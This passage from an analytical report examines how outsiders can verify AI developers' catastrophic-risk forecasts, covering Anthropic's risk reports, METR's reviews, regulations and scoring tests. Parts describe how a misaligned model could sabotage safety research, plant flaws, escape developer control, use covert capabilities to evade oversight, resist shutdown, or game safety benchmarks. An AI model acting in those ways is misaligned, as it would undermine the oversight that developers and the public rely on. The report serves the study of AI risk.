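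These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance variation in their scores is much larger than the difference due to skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events below 1%, and about 1,000 of those are enough to tell them apart under either rule. That means roughly 100,000 forecasts in all, or far fewer if the tester asks only about rare events. A tester with enough small risks to ask about can therefore detect habitual exaggeration of them. But such a test wouldn't show that the forecaster's skill carries over to extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the lack of similar cases still stands.

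They also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards high numbers, since it can penalize underestimates so heavily. But the score doesn't distort these forecasts. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% does best by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is also the correct probability given those beliefs.

The best reply to this argument is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability of the loss were below 0.1%, even if nobody states that number. One reader made a related point in a comment on the essay, noting that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that it is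 hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities in engineering on similar grounds. If a careful calculation shows little basis for confidence in a system, they call this "a benefit, not a defect" of the approach.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government should be able to justify its restrictions to everyone affected. Littlewood and Strigini put it on those who want to deploy a critical system, who should have to show that it meets its safety requirement. If neither side can produce convincing evidence, the first rule permits deployment and the second forbids it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a strong case against accepting an unexplained number on anyone's authority, but that doesn't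 settle which rule should apply to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because these forecasts resolve often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

### Forecasting rare model outputs

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a rare event will happen without waiting for it to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for harmful answers from language models, which developers may test on only a few thousand queries before the models process billions a day.

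If 900 test queries produce no harmful answers, we can conclude from the 3/p rule only that the rate is probably below about 0.33%. That is compatible with 300 harmful answers in the next 90,000 queries. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities directly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so they could calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer even if it was too small to show up in repeated attempts.

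They then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries:

1. Convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to find the highest score to expect among a much larger number of queries.

Under fairly general conditions, extreme values follow one of three tail shapes, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The logarithm of the probability has halved, and a straight-line extrapolation halves it again with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a chance of about 3%, and the worst in 100,000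 about 18%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some errors were much larger, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

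In most of these tests, only one exact sentence counted as a "harmful answer", although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted any that contained a key term as harmful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For these questions, the forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method.

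The work builds on a 2024 paper by Wu and Hilton, who estimated the probability that a model would produce a specific token (a word or part of a word) in response to artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest extensions such as adding margins of error, using less computing time on queries that are clearly safe, and updating the forecasts while a model is in use.

The method uses only ten data points, so an unusual test set can skew its forecast. It also assumes that test queries resemble the ones real users will send, but an attacker will change tactics after each refusal. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, whereas going from thousands of queries to billions would be about a millionfold. At that scale, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which Brehmer and Strokorb showed is hard to detect with scores.

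Even an accurate forecast of harmful answers would not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often people act on such answers and succeed. Developers can't measure that by sending a model more queries.

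## What do AI developers state about dangerous capabilities, and who checks it?

Real developers mostly rate risks in words such as "low" or announce whether a model has reached a threshold, unlike the developer in the running example, which publishes ten percentages a quarter. Outside evaluators have started to check these statements, but the developers largely decide what evidence the evaluators see and publish.

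### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second Risk Report in August 2026. The 186-page report covers the models that existed on July 15, including an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The main dangers it discusses are misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions), AI that automates research, and AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons.

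*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, lists the changes since the first report in February. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests. It also took the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons more seriously, after finding a gap in its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months.

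Readers can't tell how big these changes were. Going from "very low" to "low" might mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 1% to 10%, and no later outcome could show that either word was wrong.

The misalignment rating has the most structure behind it. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include doing deliberately poor safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help later models, escaping from Anthropic's control, and interfering with governments. Anthropic rates the risk from pathways it hasn't listed as low, and does the same for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It then divides the remaining risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

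expected harm = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm if it does) × (chance that safeguards fail)

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations only | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

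Nobody can multiply these words. If "low" means 10%, two lows make 1%, and if it means 1%, they make 0.01%.

Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, and if the claim is right, that is good evidence that there is little of it. If the claim is wrong, misalignment is more likely to exist and safeguards are more likely to miss it.

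Suppose, for example, that dangerous misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and safeguards have a 5% chance of failing. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But suppose there is a 4% chance that models have strong covert capabilities, and that each problem is 80% likely if they do and about 2% likely if they don't. Each problem still has roughly a 5% chance, but the chance of both is now about 2.6%, about ten times as high. The product formula gives the right answer only if its last term is the chance that safeguards fail *when the misalignment exists*, which is about 50% here.

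In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of the main dangers it considers. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their statements around thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and this pace lasts several months.

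OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High without concluding that it is. It did this for biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is a sensible precaution, but a verifier can learn little from it about how likely OpenAI thinks it is that the model is High. A company might take the same precaution because it is nearly certain that a model is High or because it can't rule out a 5% chance.

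Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. An alert threshold has to be low enough that a model that passes it won't reach the critical level before Google next runs the tests. Setting one therefore involves an implicit forecast, but Google doesn't have to state the probability that a model will reach the critical level between tests.

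### METR's review of the February report

Most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

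Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR also objected that Anthropic considered only full automation of research, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that point.

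METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one of those fields. A verifier assessing a model before release doesn't have this kind of evidence.

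METR wrote one review of the section it first received and another of a revised version, and told readers to rely on the original. It also reviewed each of the two versions of Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). Reviewing both versions stops a developer from replacing a weak argument after criticism and leaving readers with the impression that its argument was sound all along.

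### Was progress twice as fast?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is easier to check than "low". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

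In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It thought that describing the figure as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

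Anthropic's private wording would be consistent with, for example, a 30% or 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Someone who read only "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance. Publishing a percentage would have prevented this misunderstanding, though a developer has reasons to understate its probabilities when crossing a threshold brings new obligations.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

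On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

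The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the composite rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier rate was understated, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

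METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the increase. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the rate to about 1.7 on its own. Anthropic's policy describes AI as a plausible cause of the doubling and doesn't require AI to account for all of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work.

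Employees' sense of their own productivity turned out to be a poor guide to the overall rate of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that this figure is compatible with the one for overall progress, since researchers' labour is only one input. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She roughly calculates that doubling the overall rate might require making researchers about ten times faster.

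Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, in a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is a forecast without a probability or a date.

The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before its existing models had doubled the pace. To check whether Anthropic had met the threshold, a verifier would need to see its internal forecasts as well as its results. METR had seen some of these forecasts. Its description of its access, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics".

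This episode also shows that a forecast about a threshold can be hard to score, even when the threshold is a number. Suppose Anthropic had given a 40% chance in January of reaching a twofold acceleration by October. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR would still have answered "probably about two, but perhaps 1.3 or 3", so the verifier would have no clear 1 or 0 to enter into the Brier score.

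### Access and redaction

METR worked under very different terms in two reviews that it published within about two weeks of each other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks.

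| | Misalignment review, October | Acceleration assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR saw | Anthropic's internal report | The private report, internal data on training and unreleased models, about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To redact any part or veto publication | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

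A developer's veto can distort the public record even if the developer doesn't edit the reviews that do appear, because readers can't see the ones it blocked. For the acceleration assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, though METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

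Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz suggested that Congress ask to see the full report and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

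METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

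METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside a company could start operating outside its control. METR said that none of the four companies had redacted information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to asking for a forecast that a verifier could score. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give these estimates as ranges of dates or as probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta declined.

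A probability distribution over dates would give the verifier a probability for every deadline. A developer that puts 20% on the next six months and another 30% on the six months after that has stated a 50% chance of exceeding its highest tier within a year. But a range such as "2027 to 2029" also meets the requirement, even without a probability that the date falls outside it. Signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so outsiders might never see the estimates.

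The code lets signatories describe risks either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It also asks them to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's thresholds for such risks include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require an independent audit or a numerical probability.

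SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to be careful with definite claims. It may also encourage them to be vague, because a regulator could more easily show that "less than a 1% chance" was unjustified than that "low" was.

In the United States, the commitment to use outside auditors is voluntary. It is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic writes that the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but its description doesn't cover how much these outsiders must be allowed to see or publish.

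### Levels of assurance

An auditor's approval means more if the auditor could have caught a developer that was hiding something. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels" to show how much confidence an audit can support.

At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels require more access to non-public information and more checking of the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously and use methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They suggest that governments might need the highest level for an international treaty.

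METR acknowledged the same limitation in its own early work. After reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage in 2025, it wrote that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Reviewers who see only a company's internal report can find bad arguments in it, as METR did with the staff survey, but can't find test results the company left out. Access to staff and raw data makes omissions harder to hide, but if the company can refuse an evaluator's requests, the evaluator still has to guess what the refused material contained.

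### Ajeya Cotra's objection

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argued that discussions of auditing were getting ahead of the science. Developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on safety benchmarks because its training taught it to game them.

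Cotra instead wants outside investigators to produce evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult judgments.

Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Developers could learn their competitors' practices in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And the public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. For example, METR had published the methods, but not the prompts or code, from its investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face.

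The main argument for confidential verification is that some of the best evidence can't be published. Anthropic says such evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training. Without it, outsiders can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept progressing at the same rate. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

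Cotra's objection is strongest against ratings such as "low", which rule out so little that METR could agree with that rating in August while disagreeing with Anthropic about whether the models had plausibly crossed a threshold. The objection is weaker against a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2", which METR could compare with Anthropic's private estimate. Published evidence alone wouldn't have exposed the difference in wording. But Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration itself, so other scientists can't check METR's conclusion in the way Cotra wants.

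## What can a verifier check before outcomes are known?

Before outcomes are known, a verifier can test whether a developer's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether they change sensibly as evidence arrives. It can also examine the reasoning behind a probability and ask other forecasters for their own estimates.

### Checking that probabilities fit together

Suppose a developer says there is a 2% chance each quarter that one of its models will help cause a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, if none has done so earlier in the year. The chance of four quarters without such an attack is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so the chance of at least one during the year is 7.8%. If the developer also states an annual probability of 3%, its numbers are inconsistent.

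Anyone who could bet at the developer's own odds would be certain to profit. If the developer puts the chance of an attack during the year at 3%, it should be willing to sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $100 if one happens. The verifier buys this ticket. At the start of each quarter, if no attack has happened yet, the verifier sells the developer a ticket covering only that quarter, priced at 2% of its payout.

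| Quarter | Developer pays | Developer receives if an attack happens that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.88 | $94.12 |
| 2 | $1.92 | $96.04 |
| 3 | $1.96 | $98.00 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $100.00 |

If no attack happens, the four sales bring in $7.76. If one happens in the third quarter, the verifier has collected $5.76 from three sales, receives $100 on the annual ticket and pays out $98, which also comes to $7.76. The total is the same whenever the attack happens, so after subtracting the $3 paid for the annual ticket, the verifier makes $4.76 in every case.

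Nobody has to place these bets, because the fact that they would guarantee a profit already shows that the two figures are inconsistent. It doesn't show which figure is wrong. The developer could fix the inconsistency by raising the annual figure to 7.8% or by cutting the quarterly one to 0.76%, and a developer that wants its models to look safe will probably cut the quarterly figure.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI forecasters' probabilities follow ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of event P, multiplied by the probability of event Q given P, must equal the probability of both. The researchers asked a model each question separately, then graded its answers by how much a bettor could be sure of winning from them under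 a logarithmic scoring rule.

If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, the chosen threshold for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points off 100%, but the profit is about 0.057 because the logarithmic rule magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. This makes the measure useful for checking forecasts of rare dangers. The developer's two annual figures, 3% and 7.8%, would score about 0.012 and narrowly fail.

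The models dated from 2024 and failed often. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites on more than half of the question pairs. But the more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores on about 1,200 questions with known answers. The correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method. For the rule about conditional probabilities, it was between 0.69 and 0.92. Violations of the rule about opposites predicted Brier scores much less reliably, with a correlation of at least 0.60 on one set of questions and a negative correlation on the other.

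Stronger models are better at both tasks, which explains part of the link. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers until nobody could profit by betting on the differences. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten consistency rules without knowing anything about the events. That forecaster fails the conditional rule, which requires the probability of A and B to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

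AI forecasters have since improved greatly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem.

A developer that knows about these checks can pass them all by calculating every figure from one spreadsheet, whatever numbers it starts with. The verifier learns more by questioning staff who haven't conferred, without notice and with the questions worded differently. If their answers conflict, the developer probably doesn't use the published number in its own work.

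### Checking how forecasts move

Rational forecasters shouldn't expect to revise their forecasts up or down on average. If a developer expects to say 15% next month, on average, it should say 15% now. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this fact to test whether forecasts move too much or too little.

They measure the uncertainty in a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement of a series of forecasts is the sum of the squared changes. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

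(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

For a rational forecaster, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any number of revisions. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting forecast.

For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two totals average 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

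A developer whose first forecast is 10% should expect a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of 0.09. Suppose its forecasts go 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, 10% and then 0%, when the deadline passes without the event. The total is 0.17, nearly twice the expected amount. The verifier could have noticed the problem before the deadline, because the first four changes contribute 0.16 and leave the developer as uncertain as it was at the start.

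One such path proves very little, though. Suppose a rational forecaster's evidence can only move it from 10% to 0% or 30%, and from 30% to 10% or 100%. About one path in six will have a total movement of at least 0.17. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, whatever the evidence, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% will exceed a total of 1.64 at most 5% of the time, and they call such limits conservative. The developer would have to swing between 10% and 30% more than 40 times to exceed that total. No single path can show that a forecaster moved too little, since real evidence may arrive in tiny steps, such as one more day without an incident.

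Luck averages out over many paths. In the simple case just described, an average movement of 0.17 across 40 independent questions that all started at 10% would be about three standard errors above 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this kind of test only when the movements add up to at least 3, which takes about 33 questions starting at 10%, or about 300 starting at 1%. The questions also need to be independent, because one training breakthrough can move a whole list of forecasts.

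In this test, forecasts from more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events showed 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly equaled the reduction in uncertainty once rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise were removed.

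Random errors in the reported numbers also look like overreaction. Errors of about five percentage points add 0.005 to the expected movement at each revision, or 0.06 over twelve monthly revisions, which is large compared with 0.09. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, examines the same problem. A verifier testing an AI forecaster should first average several answers to each question.

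Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) checks for this by grouping belief changes by the time left until the outcome, which it uses as a proxy for the strength of the evidence.

A developer can pass the test by never changing its forecast, since zero movement matches zero reduction in uncertainty. It can also pass by updating perfectly from false assumptions about the world. A verifier needs a different test to detect steady drift. If a developer's forecasts rise almost every quarter, its earlier ones were predictably too low, even if each rise was small.

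### Checking the reasoning

A verifier can ask for the full calculation behind a stated probability, along with its assumptions and the evidence for each input. The verifier can then rerun the calculation with other plausible inputs to see how much the probability changes. This check doesn't require outcomes, unlike the tests that require a forecaster's whole theory.

Suppose the developer got its annual 3% by multiplying three estimates. The table shows how that figure changes when the verifier varies one estimate at a time.

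| Input | Developer's estimate | Plausible range | Resulting annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can carry out such an attack | 30% | 20–60% | 2–6% |
| If so, an attacker gets past the safeguards | 20% | 10–60% | 1.5–9% |
| If so, the attack does over $1 billion in damage | 50% | 30–70% | 1.8–4.2% |

The estimate for the safeguards matters most, so the verifier should spend its time testing them. The estimated chance of an attack ranges from 0.6% with every input at the bottom of its range to 25% with every input at the top. The calculation may also leave out a risk, such as thieves stealing the model and using it without safeguards. If that adds an independent 2% chance of an attack, the total rises to about 5%.

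GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models bioterrorism in stages, with six parameters, so a critic can dispute one parameter without rejecting the whole estimate. The model draws on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey, and interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts.

The inputs often come from tests of AI models, which rest on their own assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should have to publish and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts should review them. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the evaluators have thought of every way it could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the evaluators got the model to perform at its best. Forecasts about future models also assume that warning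 signs will appear early enough to act on.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own. They think regulators should halt development where the justification is inadequate. A verifier who finds that rule too strict can still use the list of assumptions, by widening the plausible range of any input that depends on an unsupported one.

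One input can change a forecast substantially. Five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They said their modelling might contain errors, but these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. METR wouldn't have found a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3 surprising, so a verifier would want to see the dates their model gives for each.

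A developer can also start from the answer it wants and choose inputs that produce it. To make this harder, the verifier can collect each input from a different specialist who hasn't seen the rest of the calculation.

### Asking forecasters who haven't seen the number

People who have seen a figure tend to give estimates close to it. The verifier should therefore give the developer's evidence to several outside forecasters, with the developer's own probability removed, and collect their estimates privately before they talk to each other. If their estimates range from 5% to 12% and the developer's is 3%, the developer may still be right, but it should be able to point to the evidence that explains the gap. If the forecasters agree with the developer, their agreement is weaker evidence for its estimate when the developer chose what they saw.

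Stated probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a public survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that the effect had probably been smaller among the tournament's participants.

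The tournament shows how far well-informed people can disagree. The institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams for several months, and the institute paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts about AI in a post written with the institute.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
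|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause, by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |

Few participants changed their minds. A verifier who averaged the two groups would get a number that hardly anyone in either group believed, so the verifier should report the range as well.

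### Reciprocal scoring

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2100 today. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores.

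A verifier could split its forecasters into two panels and pay each person for getting close to the other panel's median. Someone who expects the other panel to study the evidence carefully then has a reason to study it too and report what it supports.

But this payment rewards any shared belief, even a false one. If everybody expects the other panel to say 3%, everybody does best by saying 3%, even someone with good evidence for 10%. A person who knows nothing about AI but knows the other panel well can get an excellent score.

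Something like this may have happened in the tournament. Participants who predicted others well also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

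Predictions about a panel are also easy to confuse with predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a report on its expert AI panel because of an error involving a question of this kind, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### How the panels have done since

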